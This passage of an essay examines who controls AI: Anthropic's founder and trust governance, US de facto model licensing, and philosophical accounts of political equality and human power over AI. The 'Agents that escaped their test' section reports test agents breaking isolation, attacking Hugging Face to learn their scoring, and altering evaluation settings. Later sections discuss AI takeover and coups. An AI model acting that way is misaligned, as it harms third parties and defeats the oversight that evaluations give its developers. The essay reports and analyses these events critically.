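If most of the founders agree, the public's votes can't change the result. Otherwise, the founders' share of the votes splits the same way as the public's. The arrangement ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If only three are left, two of them might together control more than half of the votes.

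Lichtenberg's figures imply that the founders together own about 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits and the same control. Among the East Asian companies that Claessens and colleagues studied, those with a gap like this between control and share of profits tended to have a lower value. That finding may not apply here, since people who give away most of their fortune probably aren't trying to loot the company. The gap matters more if the founders make a sincere mistake, because they would bear little of the loss and the public shareholders couldn't overrule them.

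The main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members currently include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust could use its majority on the board to replace the chief executive. But the blogger loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trustees choose their own successors and that the agreement governing the trust isn't public. Before the share sale, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty. It therefore had no majority in practice, because each side had three directors and the chief executive, who is one of the founders, could break a tie.

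According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them. If enough founders leave, the trust will run the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not one designed for AI safety.

Anyone can now read about most of these arrangements because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose them, so problems are easier to discover. Inside the company, the power to act on a problem rests mostly with the seven founders and four sitting trustees. They can check each other, which is better than having one person in charge, but outsiders can't replace any of them. Suppliers may have more influence than their votes suggest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing and bought about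 $1 billion of its stock. Broadcom can therefore put pressure on Anthropic without winning a vote. The people whose jobs or safety depend on Anthropic's AI mostly have neither shares nor equipment to withhold, so they have to rely on the government.

### Licensing without published rules

The American government showed in 2026 that it can act quickly. A June executive order asked AI companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order called this voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that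 the result is licensing in practice.

These events answer part of the worry that AI companies have become too powerful to regulate, but they also move the problem of accountability to the government. In an ordinary licensing system, a company knows the criteria and can appeal, and outsiders can compare decisions. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. If officials blocked a safe model to punish a company, or approved a dangerous one to reward a friend, the public might never find out. The companies might not complain either, since they will need the same officials' approval for their next model.

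Voters can replace the president but not Anthropic's founders. But an election comes every four years and covers every issue at once, and voters can't punish a decision they don't know about. Congress and the courts can act sooner if somebody gives them the facts. Publishing the rules and the reasons for each decision would therefore make the government much more accountable for how it uses this power, without slowing it down.

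### Agents that escaped their test

The clearest evidence on whether companies control their own AI comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

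By Lazar's test, OpenAI didn't have effective control over the agents during the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack wasn't an attempt to take over a company or a country. OpenAI also says that a few agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed settings in the evaluation. That is more worrying than the attack, because a company relies on evaluations to find out what its AI will do. Agents that can alter an evaluation can mislead the few people responsible for them.

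People outside OpenAI learned about the problem, and METR published its findings the following month, but only those running or hosting the systems could have stopped the agents at the time. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can punish the company and make it more careful, but it comes months late and would be no use after an irreversible disaster.

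OpenAI can easily replace the agents, but replacing its leaders is harder, as its board discovered when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The employees won because OpenAI couldn't build AI without them. Their threat protected a leader from the people meant to hold him accountable, but employees could also use it against a leader who was abusing power. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, and as it does more, threatening to resign will give employees less leverage.

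## Does equality among people matter if people together control little?

Voters could keep their equal votes while AI takes over the work, advice and law enforcement that used to make those votes count. Whether their equality would still matter depends on why people should have an equal say, and philosophers disagree about that.

### When nobody has a vote

In *Having enough of a say*, Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) compare a country where everyone has a vote (All) with one where nobody does (None), and point out that both give everyone an equal say. Hardly anyone believes None is as good as All, so something besides equality must make democracy worth having.

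Philosophers call this a levelling-down objection. Levelling down makes a distribution more equal by taking from some people and giving nothing to others, and a strict egalitarian has to see some good in that. Derek Parfit made the objection famous in debates about who should have how much. David Estlund, who thinks some inequality of influence is worth accepting, raised it against political equality.

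Living people would have no control over their laws if they only followed rules that the dead left behind. Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl (2022) imagined a high-tech version, in which a reliable deity writes an algorithm that produces perfectly just laws based on a society's current conditions. Bengtson and Nielsen say their argument doesn't depend on whether anything like this is likely. An AI system that wrote every law would be fairly similar, except that nobody could guarantee that the laws would be just.

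An egalitarian might reply that None isn't equal. A parent is good if they treat their two children equally and bad if they don't, but someone without children is neither a good parent nor a bad one. Perhaps a country where nobody has a say is likewise neither equal nor unequal. Bengtson and Nielsen answer that the childless person has no child who could complain, whereas the people in None exist and have no say. That seems right, and it applies to AI because people who lose control of it still exist.

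Egalitarians can also hold that people should have influence and that it should be equal. Bengtson and Nielsen think this view relies on the idea that everyone needs a certain amount of influence. Perhaps it does, but egalitarians need that idea anyway to judge how far everyone's share can sensibly be reduced for the sake of equality. Suppose the two sides in a debate would get 50 and 60 minutes. Someone who values equality might cut both to 40 minutes, since each side could still make its case. But it would be foolish to cut both to two minutes, and an egalitarian can't explain why without setting a minimum.

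A minimum also helps explain which inequalities are worst. In the usual examples of political injustice, such as denying women the vote, people have less say than others and also far too little, so we can't tell from these examples which is the main problem. A voter who can't afford to donate to campaigns has less influence than a rich donor, but can still vote, protest and write to a newspaper. That may well be unfair, but it isn't nearly as bad as having no vote. AI could produce the opposite case, in which people have perfectly equal influence but none of them has enough.

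### Enough of a say

Political sufficiency is the view that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not the shares are equal. Bengtson and Nielsen argue that it still supports one person, one vote, because political influence is a positional good, meaning that its value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A master's degree, for example, is worth much more in a job market where everyone else has a bachelor's degree than in one where everyone else has a doctorate. Likewise, a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else in the country has a vote, but has less influence than anyone else if all the others have two.

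Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that an unequal say necessarily leaves somebody with too little. In their clearest example, two selfish people are deciding how to divide a cake. If A has 51% of the votes and B has 49%, A decides everything, and B would be no worse off with 1%.

"Necessarily" is too strong for large groups. Suppose that in a group of five million, one randomly chosen person has two votes and everyone else has one. Under the coin-toss assumption, each ordinary voter has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being decisive, practically the same as if all votes were equal. The person with two votes has double that chance, but the others lose almost nothing. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that if the extra vote is too small to leave anyone with too little, it is also too small to matter to an egalitarian. An egalitarian could still object to the insult, since the law would favour one citizen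 for no reason.

They think the reverse case is worse, where everyone has two votes except one person, who has one. But that person's voting power depends on the exact number of people. If there are five million, the single vote can never decide anything. It would matter only if everyone else's yes votes came to 4,999,999, one short of a majority, but those votes always add up to an even number. If one more person with two votes joins, the single vote becomes exactly as powerful as anyone else's pair. Counting votes is therefore a poor guide to who has enough influence. Bengtson and Nielsen accept this and add that someone in a permanent minority may have too little influence even with an extra vote.

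One attraction of political sufficiency is that it can explain why a dictatorship is worse than a democracy in which one person has an extra vote. The dictator's subjects have no say, while the democracy's ordinary voters have nearly as much as they would under equal votes. An egalitarian might instead measure inequality by counting how many people have more say than the worst-off. By that measure the dictatorship is no worse, because only one person is above the rest in both cases.

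Bengtson and Nielsen don't discuss AI, but their argument seems to apply to it. If a person's influence is worth less when other people have more, it should also be worth less when machines have more. Take the five-person committee again, with equal votes and majority rule, and suppose that an AI system's influence on the result works like a block of extra votes:

| AI system's votes | Voting power of each person | Voting power of the AI system |
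|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | None |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

The five people are equal to one another in every row, and half of all possible divisions still pass a proposal. But by the last row the people have no power, like the citizens of None, even though they still vote. Equal votes among humans therefore don't guarantee that any human has enough of a say.

An AI system could gain this kind of influence without any formal votes by choosing which options the committee sees, or by carrying out some decisions and stalling others. But an AI system that reliably did what the five people decided would gain no such influence, however much of the work it did.

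Political sufficiency is hard to apply because nobody has said how much influence is enough. Bengtson and Nielsen consider a country that keeps adding voters until each vote hardly matters, and they conclude that there may be reasonable limits to the size of an electorate. Such limits are hard to apply to decisions about AI, because one company's system can affect all 8 billion people, and a single vote among so many would hardly matter. People could settle many questions about AI in smaller electorates, but not whether anyone may build a system that endangers everybody.

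Bengtson and Nielsen also hold that plenty of one important good can't make up for too little of another. If they are right, people whom AI kept rich, healthy and powerless would have a serious complaint. Much of the argument depends on this claim, and some people would reject it. A patient whose disease only AI could cure might gladly give up a tiny chance of deciding a worldwide vote for the cure. The patient could still object if the same bargain took away everyone's power to change the arrangement later.

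### Nobody above anybody else

Relational equality is the ideal that no person ranks above or below another in power or standing. It can explain why equal votes matter even if a vote brings little influence. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) defends a version that he set out in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*. He thinks each of us has a claim against inferiority, a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

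One person can be another's inferior because the other has power over them or has more power over third parties. Kolodny gives the example of a society in which drivers often give lifts to white hitchhikers and never to black ones. The drivers don't interfere with anyone's choices by refusing a lift, but white people can still get things from others that black people can't.

Some differences in power are unobjectionable, and a difference matters less if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. The state's power is none of these, and although the state is a collective body, the officials who decide what it does are people. Kolodny thinks equal influence over officials' decisions helps to keep this power from making them our superiors. If nobody has more opportunity to influence a decision than I do, then nobody becomes my superior by making it.

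This ideal is less demanding than it sounds. For Kolodny, two voters have equal influence over a result if they would be equally likely to decide it under the coin-toss assumption. He admits that the assumption is unrealistic, and that a minority who lost every vote could have equal influence in this sense.

He also distinguishes procedures that are merely equal from those that are also positive. A lottery for military service is merely equal, because everyone has the same influence over who has to serve, which is none. A vote is equal and positive, because everyone has some influence. A claim against inferiority gives us reason to want equal influence, but no general reason to want positive influence. Merely equal procedures have an advantage, since an interest group can capture a vote but not a fair lottery. Kolodny has written favourably of old laws for a similar reason, which is that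 the dead are not superior to anyone.

Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be each other's superiors or inferiors, so nobody could be the inferior of an AI system in his sense. If AI systems made every decision and no human had any influence over them, people might therefore have no complaint of inferiority. Their influence would still be equal, but merely equal, because each person would have none.

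That would be true only if no people controlled the AI systems. If a company's executives could change an AI system's instructions, they would have power over everyone the system governed. An AI system that was accountable to nobody could also create a hierarchy among people. Kolodny says that even if everyone is equally powerless to change a society's norms and practices, people have a complaint if those practices give some of them more power or regard than others. The same should apply to an AI system that gave more weight to the complaints of the rich.

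### Machines with and without a will

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares Kolodny's ideal with his own, freedom from domination. Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, the tradition that defines freedom as not having a master. An agent dominates someone if it can interfere more or less at will in choices important for a good life in their society, such as where to live or what to say, even if it never does. An employee whose boss could fire them for their political opinions isn't free to speak, even if the boss never minds what they say.

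Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that, by this standard, machines could make people freer as well as more equal. They object to the discretion of officials. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has to judge what is suspicious, so even people who live under good laws depend on the officer's judgement and have a reason to be deferential. A red-light camera exercises no such discretion, so drivers have no reason to defer to it. Sparks and Jayaram would also automate some decisions about tax, immigration and perhaps even parole.

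One objection is that a machine carries out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram agree that a bank's loan algorithm probably does. But they think a public system could avoid this if elected representatives adopted it, people could contest its decisions, and those decisions depended only on factors that everyone could accept as relevant. Even a rule that nobody voted for is better than an official's whim in one way, because people can learn the rule and plan around it.

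Sparks and Jayaram also try to explain why many people would still hate to have a machine send them to prison. A judge can feel the force of a defendant's blame, and this gives the defendant a little influence and a kind of equality with the judge. A machine can't take part in that relationship. They aren't sure how much this matters in politics.

Automation of this kind could increase total human control, since officials with discretion can depart from what voters decided, while a well-designed machine would apply the rule as written. But this argument applies only to machines that administer laws people have made. Sparks and Jayaram set aside AI with something like a will of its own, which they considered remote from their concerns.

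Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers that kind of AI. He begins with Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who said in 1970 that once computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have concluded that they must ensure superintelligent AI is friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the point, because even a dog with a kind owner can run all over the house only if the owner allows it.

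People under a friendly superintelligence would be no freer than the dog. The superintelligence might ask them what they wanted before acting, but if they rejected its plan, they couldn't stop it from going ahead. Citizens, by contrast, can vote out a democratic government or, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, even if the AI would be friendly. Equality among people doesn't help much here, because people could be one another's equals and still all be unable to stop the superintelligence.

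By Sparrow's very high standard, AI dominates people if it could harm them should it want to, even if it never would want to. Only AI that couldn't want to harm them would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such AI, and he adds that permanently fixing a machine's motives would be dangerous if its idea of our interests came to differ from ours.

Pettit's distinction between domination and the risk of domination limits this worry. An agent that can already interfere in my life dominates me, however unlikely it is to do so. If such an agent doesn't exist yet but might one day, I face only a risk of domination, which I should worry about in proportion to its probability. Pettit isn't writing about AI, but the distinction is useful here. An AI system that already ran the army and the police would dominate people, however kind it was. The chance that a future system will gain such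 power is a reason for caution, but it doesn't mean we have already lost our freedom.

When Sparks and Jayaram say that machines don't dominate, they mean machines without a will, while Sparrow means machines that have one. Pettit's account of agency can help tell the two apart. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its own representation of them. Some agents have a ready plan for each of a few situations, and others make new plans as needed. A red-light camera has at most one ready plan, and it can't decide to fine a driver who stopped. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face made new plans, but they didn't dominate the public because they had no lasting power over it. Still, AI that pursues goals its makers didn't choose is no longer as remote as it seemed when Sparks and Jayaram wrote.

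### What a kind master can't fix

Pettit also shows how differently his ideal and Kolodny's treat a kind ruler. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the laws and customs of the time. Suppose he had only goodwill toward her and even regretted having this power. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, Nora would no longer be subordinate to him, because subordination requires the stronger person to use or welcome the power, or the weaker one to submit to it. On Pettit's account, Torvald would still dominate her because he could change his mind, and only a change in the law would make her free.

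Unlike subordination, domination can also go unnoticed by its victim. If people lose control of AI gradually, they might feel like one another's equals and nobody's subjects while AI systems gain the power to overrule them. A survey that asked people whether they felt free would not detect this.

Kolodny objects to Pettit that if citizens together are strong enough to check the state, they also seem strong enough to dominate any one citizen. If so, a humanity with great total control would be one more master. Pettit answers that the people are a team with a few ready plans, such as elections, court cases and protests, but no plan for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

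Pettit's answer is reassuring about majorities only while no such plan exists, and majorities have often persecuted minorities. His answer is also less comforting about AI, because it implies that a team can act only if its members know what to do and expect others to do their part. People have ready plans for replacing a government but hardly any for stopping an AI system that runs in forty countries. Even if 8 billion people had equal votes and the same opinion, they might not be able to act on it.

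### Writing the laws together

Humanity can have little control without anyone dominating it. In an arms race that nobody wanted, for example, no agent dominates all of humanity, and the race itself is not anyone's superior. People may still object that they aren't deciding their own future. To explain that objection, we need an account of why it is good for people to decide things together.

Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, proposes that a state should treat each citizen as an equal co-author of the law. He thinks political equality means equal influence, whereas most philosophers say it means an equal opportunity to influence decisions. He supports his view with the case of Australia, where the government gave all First Nations adults the right to vote in federal elections in 1962 but exempted them until 1983 from the legal duty to enrol that applied to everyone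 else. Overall turnout was about 95%, but several scholars think turnout among First Nations citizens was far lower.

Wodak argues that First Nations citizens had no less opportunity to vote than anyone else, but had less influence, and that legislators intended this. He doesn't think racial discrimination fully explains what was wrong. He says that if the state had exempted people from having to vote by lottery, those exempted would still have had a legitimate complaint about political inequality. This is less convincing, because a lottery would spread the exemptions across every group, so no group would predictably lose influence, and anyone exempted could still vote.

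The standard argument against requiring equal influence is that some people don't care about politics. If one citizen goes to every meeting and another would rather stay at home, it seems fine for the first to have more influence. Wodak replies that his ideal concerns how the state should treat its citizens. It gives the state a reason to make voting compulsory, but it requires much less of the state outside voting, where some people are more passionate or persuasive than others.

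Equal influence alone has the same weakness as equal opportunity, because people in None have exactly equal influence. Co-authorship also requires some influence, since people who had no effect on a law didn't write it. Lovett and Zuehl also defend democracy as a form of self-government in which citizens are joint authors, and they think it is clearly better for everyone to have a vote than for nobody to have one. Even if the deity's algorithm produced perfect laws, citizens would lack the good of having made their laws themselves.

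Kolodny doubts that a group must be democratic to govern itself, since a nation under a native king isn't under foreign rule. Many philosophers also doubt that one voter among millions is an author of what the electorate decides. The best reply is probably Rawls's example of an orchestra, in which each violinist helps to make the symphony even though it would sound much the same without them. Voters in a small electorate seem to contribute in the same way, but among 8 billion people, each person's contribution may be too slight for most of them to care about.

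Of the reasons to value equality among people, joint authorship depends most on how much people control together. If voters pass a law on AI, and AI systems or their owners ignore it, the voters haven't shaped what AI does. Giving them more equal votes wouldn't change that. They would need courts, inspectors and engineers who could put the law into practice.

### Small shares of a small total

Equal influence can still be worth protecting when people together control little, because someone with a larger share could use it against the others. Prisoners have little control over how a prison runs, but it matters a great deal to them if the guards let one prisoner decide who eats. Similarly, people who had lost most of their influence over AI might still fight over what was left, such as the right to appeal its decisions or to ask it for scarce goods. Whoever controlled those rights would have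 power over everyone else. Kolodny's claim against inferiority would therefore apply to relations among people even if machines mostly ran the world.

A small remaining power can also be used to seize the rest. Suppose AI systems settle 95 of every 100 public questions and people settle the other five, one of which is who may change the systems' instructions. By simple count, people control 5% of the questions, but a person who alone decided who may change the instructions could rewrite them and take control of the other 95. The AI-enabled coups that Forethought describes could begin this way, with authority over the AI that nobody else shares. Wodak notes a similar pattern in ordinary politics, where parties in office rig electoral rules to stay in power.

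An opponent of equality could argue that if humanity has lost most of its control to AI, one person with a decisive share of what remains might win control back quickly, while 8 billion people with equal shares might each wait for somebody else to act. That is a real advantage in an emergency. But a person who regained control alone would not need to share it, and by then nobody else would have the power to make them.

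The distribution of influence also determines who loses when the total falls. Humanity is disenfranchised in Bales's sense whether AI takes control from a dictator or a democracy, but ordinary people lose more in a democracy, because every citizen loses a share in writing the laws. A dictator loses nearly everything when AI takes control from him, but his subjects lose little influence because they had little. Their lives might even improve if the AI is kinder than he was.

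A dictator's subjects still lose something if control passes to AI. A human dictator grows old and depends on people who may desert him, so his subjects have some hope of governing themselves later. They might lose that hope under AI that doesn't age or need them. The way control passes to AI matters as well. A dictator could hand it over without asking anyone, while a democracy could hold a vote, limit what it gave away and require another vote after ten years. Its citizens would at least have made the decision themselves, and they could use the second vote to take back control if the AI still had to obey the result.

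## How much inequality of influence is worth accepting for more control overall?

People who want humanity to keep control of AI might accept smaller shares of that control if the total grew enough. Anyone who proposes this exchange has to explain how much inequality a given gain can justify. The philosopher David Estlund proposed conditions for such an exchange in political debate. More recently, two researchers wrote a formula that an AI system could use to weigh one person's power against another's.

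### More input for everyone

In *Political Quality* (2000), Estlund argues that a society should accept some inequality if it produces more political debate, because more debate leads to better decisions. He separates a person's input, the absolute amount they contribute to politics, from their influence, which is their fraction of everyone's input. Influence always adds up to 100%, so one person can gain it only if others lose it, but everyone's input can rise at once. For example, if everyone writes twice as many letters to their representatives, everyone's input doubles and nobody's influence changes.

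Estlund agrees with egalitarians that a given amount of input to political debate does more good when people share it equally, because people with a much larger share tend to slant the system in their favour, sometimes without realising it. But he also assumes that more input improves decisions if the degree of inequality stays the same. In his simplest model, each extra unit of input removes a fixed fraction of the gap between current decisions and perfect ones. If that fraction is a tenth and voters now choose the better policy 50% of the time, one more unit raises the figure to 55%, and another to 59.5%. Enough extra input could therefore make up for the harm that inequality does.

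Estlund doesn't accept every unequal arrangement that raises total input. Dividing the same total unequally would be worse than dividing it equally, so a departure from equality has to increase the total to be an improvement. He also assumes that when some people gain input, the damage outweighs the benefit unless everyone who has less than them gains too. So a departure from equality improves decisions only if everyone's input rises. He compares positions rather than particular people, so if a rich donor and a poor one swapped places, nothing would have changed. The person with the least input under the new arrangement has to have more than the person with the least under the old one.

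Estlund also refuses to give anyone more influence for being wiser. Some people probably are better judges of policy, but reasonable citizens will always disagree about who they are, so a government can't justify ranking people by wisdom to all of those citizens. He therefore rejects John Stuart Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes and would keep one person, one vote.

### Buying influence at a rising price

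Estlund illustrates his view with a city of 200,000 voters, about the size of Providence, Rhode Island. He supposes that the city can fairly provide each voter with $5 to donate to political campaigns, for a total of $1 million. It then lets people buy up to five vouchers, each of which gives a campaign $50. The first voucher costs $50 and each one after that costs 75% more than the last, so the fifth costs $468.95. The city uses the surcharges to give a free voucher to everyone who doesn't buy any.

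Estlund supposes that 5% of voters buy vouchers, divided equally among those who buy one, two, three, four and five:

| Voters | Vouchers bought | Price paid by each | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000 | None | Nothing | $5 | $19 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| 2,000 | 2 | $137.50 | $5 | $105 |
| 2,000 | 3 | $290.63 | $5 | $155 |
| 2,000 | 4 | $558.60 | $5 | $205 |
| 2,000 | 5 | $1,027.55 | $5 | $255 |

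The buyers pay $4,128,560. Of this, $1.5 million goes to campaigns as the face value of their vouchers, and the remaining $2,628,560 pays for free vouchers worth about $14 each. Total input rises from $1 million to $5,128,560. The biggest spenders each have about 13 times as much input as an ordinary voter, but a candidate could raise as much from 13 or 14 ordinary voters in a coffee shop as from one of the biggest spenders.

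Everyone gains only if some people want influence enough to overpay for it. The 1% of voters who buy five vouchers provide 59% of the subsidy. If nobody bought more than one, there would be no surcharges, and most voters would still have $5 while a few had $55. Estlund made up the purchase figures and acknowledges that we can't tell whether the extra input in this example would outweigh the inequality. He shows that everyone's input could rise, which doesn't establish that decisions would improve.

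The city might also reach the same total of $5.2 million of input without any inequality, if it could fairly tax people enough to give every voter $26. Estlund replies that a just society can demand only so much in taxes for this purpose, and that vouchers can raise more beyond that limit. That is true, but he simply assumes that the limit is $5. In response to similar arguments for unequal pay, the philosopher G.A. Cohen asked why fair-minded people would need special rewards before they contributed more. One could ask the same about the voucher buyers.

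### Is more input worth a smaller share?

An ordinary voter's input almost quadruples under the voucher scheme, but their influence falls by 27%. The 95% of voters who buy no vouchers go from 95% of the influence to 70%. The 1% who buy five vouchers end with 10%.

Whether ordinary voters should welcome this depends on how campaigns spend the money. If they explain their policies, voters can learn from the advertisements no matter who paid for them, and the total spent matters most. If they try to drown out their opponents, each side's share matters most, and the poorer side may do worse with $19 each than it did with $5. Political influence is at least partly a positional good, so both effects are likely. Estlund accepts that the lost influence counts against the scheme, but he doesn't say how heavily.

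Dworkin argued in 1996 that American campaigns could spend much less without depriving voters of any information, because their advertising was repetitive and negative. Estlund replies that people often learn through repetition and that a negative claim can be informative. He adds that equal spending would have meant cutting Bill Clinton's and Bob Dole's budgets to roughly what Ralph Nader could afford, and voters would surely have learned less.

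Another objection is that Estlund's example, a debate cut to two minutes a side, shows the harm of having too little influence rather than the harm of equality. An egalitarian who sets a minimum can reject that debate too.

This objection succeeds against the debate example, but the vouchers are harder to dismiss because nothing in Estlund's story implies that $1 million is too little. If that amount already lets voters learn what they need to know, an egalitarian can decline the other $4.1 million without losing much. But some of that money might still improve decisions, and the egalitarian would then be giving up that improvement. Also, although the scheme guarantees every voter some input, it doesn't guarantee candidates any money, so someone with few supporters might be unable to campaign at all.

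### From campaign money to AI

Estlund's argument, which wasn't about AI, applies best to work that improves decisions no matter who does it. If a rich foundation pays for a hundred extra safety tests of an AI system, everybody can use the results, and nobody else's tests become less informative. The foundation has more input than other people, but humanity knows more about the system it is trying to control.

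The argument is much weaker for direct command of AI. When two people give a system conflicting orders, it can obey only one, so more control for one person means less for the other. In Estlund's city, people who buy vouchers still have to persuade voters, and every voter has one vote. Someone who can instruct a powerful AI system directly may not have to persuade anybody. The city could also repeal its vouchers after a bad election, while people might never be able to take back control from a small group with superintelligent AI.

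Estlund's test also excludes some arrangements that would increase humanity's total control. In the earlier calculation with 8 billion people, moving from the equal world to the one dominated by a thousand people fails the test because an ordinary person would have less control. If the thousand held only half of the larger total, an ordinary person would have four times as much control as in the equal world, and the move would pass. But each of the thousand would then have eight million times as much control as an ordinary person. Estlund says that everyone must gain but that this isn't sufficient, because a very unequal distribution could still do more harm than good. He gives no figure for how much inequality is too much, though eight million to one is far more unequal than 13 to one.

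Estlund's refusal to rank people by wisdom also counts against the common argument that AI should be left to its developers because they understand it best. He would let a government hire the best-qualified people to regulate AI, as long as voters had authorised the job and the way of filling it, at least indirectly. But he could not accept that a company's leaders should have more say over everyone's future just because they are better judges of it.

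### How to measure one person's power

An AI system that serves many people will help some more than others, so its designers need a rule for when that is acceptable. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving an AI system the sole objective of increasing human power, with a built-in preference for spreading it. The system would estimate how well people could achieve each goal they might have. It wouldn't try to discover what they want, because their wants change and are hard to infer.

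Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. For each possible goal, the AI system estimates *C*, the probability that a person who had the goal would achieve it, reduced somewhat if it would take a long time. *C* is 1 if the person has already achieved the goal and 0 if they can't. The system then squares these numbers, adds them and takes the logarithm to base 2:

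*I* = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + *C*₃² + …)

The result, *I*, is the person's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits, because 2³ is 8. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliability, so a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who can aim for any of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time has 0 bits, since 4 × 0.5² is 1. A person's power can be negative if chance decides everything that happens to them.

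The estimates also allow for human error. An older measure from information theory, called empowerment, captures how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. A system that maximised it would offer as many options as possible. But people choose badly when they have too many, so Heitzig and Potham's system would offer a moderate number. In their model, this is about six for someone who usually chooses correctly but not always.

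### Adding up different people's power

To combine the power of several people, the 2026 formula gives each person a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, adds the penalties and turns the total into a score:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

The inequality-aversion parameter is ξ (the Greek letter xi). At ξ = 1, each extra bit halves a person's penalty. Moving someone from 0 bits to 1 reduces the total penalty by 0.5, while moving someone from 10 bits to 11 reduces it by only about 0.0005. The system therefore improves its score much more by helping people with little power. With a lower ξ, the penalties fall more slowly, so large gains for a powerful person count for more.

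The 2025 version sets ξ at 1 and transforms the total differently, but with the same ξ, the two formulas rank groups of people in the same order at any one moment. Both also score whole futures, with less weight on later moments and lower scores if people's power fluctuates or depends on luck. The system chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Its designers want this because the formula surely leaves out something important about power, and a system that maximized its score might do great damage to whatever the formula leaves out.

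Three groups of ten people show what ξ does. In the first, everyone has 2 bits. In the second, nine people have 3 bits and one has 20. In the third, nine have 1 bit and one has 40.

| | All ten at 2 | Nine at 3, one at 20 | Nine at 1, one at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20 | 47 | 49 |
| Worst-off person's level | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026 formula, ξ = 0.1 | −3.12 | −2.92 | −3.08 |
| 2026 formula, ξ = 1 | −1.32 | −0.17 | −2.17 |

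Scores below zero are normal for groups, and only the order of the scores matters. The plain sum ranks the group with one person at 40 bits highest, although the other nine can each choose between only two outcomes. If we rank groups only by their worst-off person, that group comes last. The formula ranks the group with nine people at 3 bits first at both settings, as Estlund's test would, because every position in it is better than in the equal group.

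The value of ξ determines whether the formula favors giving ten people 2 bits each or giving nine people 1 bit each and one person 40. At ξ = 1, the equal group ranks first by a wide margin. At ξ = 0.1, it ranks last, even though a system with that setting is still somewhat averse to inequality. The order of these two groups changes at about ξ = 0.15. Below about 0.005, the formula ranks all three groups in the same order as the plain sum does.

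Even at ξ = 1, the formula mostly penalises having little power. It gives nearly the same score whether one person has 20 bits or 40, as long as the other nine keep what they have. It never favours levelling down, because taking power from one person without giving any to others always lowers the score. Someone who values relational equality would find this too permissive, because in the group that the formula ranks highest, one person can choose among about a million outcomes and everyone else among eight.

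Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 to protect a person's last choice between two options. At that setting, nothing the AI system gives one other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. But if two other people each rise from 1 bit to slightly more than 2, the score improves, and the system has a reason to take away the third person's last choice. To prevent this when *k* other people start at 1 bit, however much they gain, ξ has to be at least log₂(*k* + 1). That is about 3.3 for nine others and about 33 for the rest of humanity. At 33, the score would depend almost entirely on the weakest person in the world. A legal right that no total could outweigh would protect people's last choices more simply.

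### What the score can miss

Scoring people individually can favour rules that stop a group from acting. Suppose the five-person committee votes once on a proposal. Under majority rule, each member has a 69% chance of getting their way, whichever outcome they want, which gives them a score of −0.08 bits. Under unanimity, a member who wants the proposal to fail can always stop it, but one who wants it to pass succeeds only one time in 16. Each member then scores slightly more than 0 bits, because squaring the chances gives extra credit for a certain veto. At ξ = 1, the group scores −2.32 under unanimity, −2.40 under majority rule and −3.09 under a dictator. An AI system that followed this formula would correctly rank majority rule above a dictator, but it would rank unanimity first, and the committee would then pass only one proposal in 32.

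The formula also doesn't directly measure total human control. A majority of voters may be able to shut down a data centre although none of them can do it alone. If an AI system gave everyone money and a capable personal assistant but made the data centre impossible to shut down, most people's individual scores might rise. Heitzig and Potham suggest in a note that one could also measure the power of groups over their shared goals, but they haven't developed the idea. Including this measure would bring the score closer to what people mean by humanity controlling AI.

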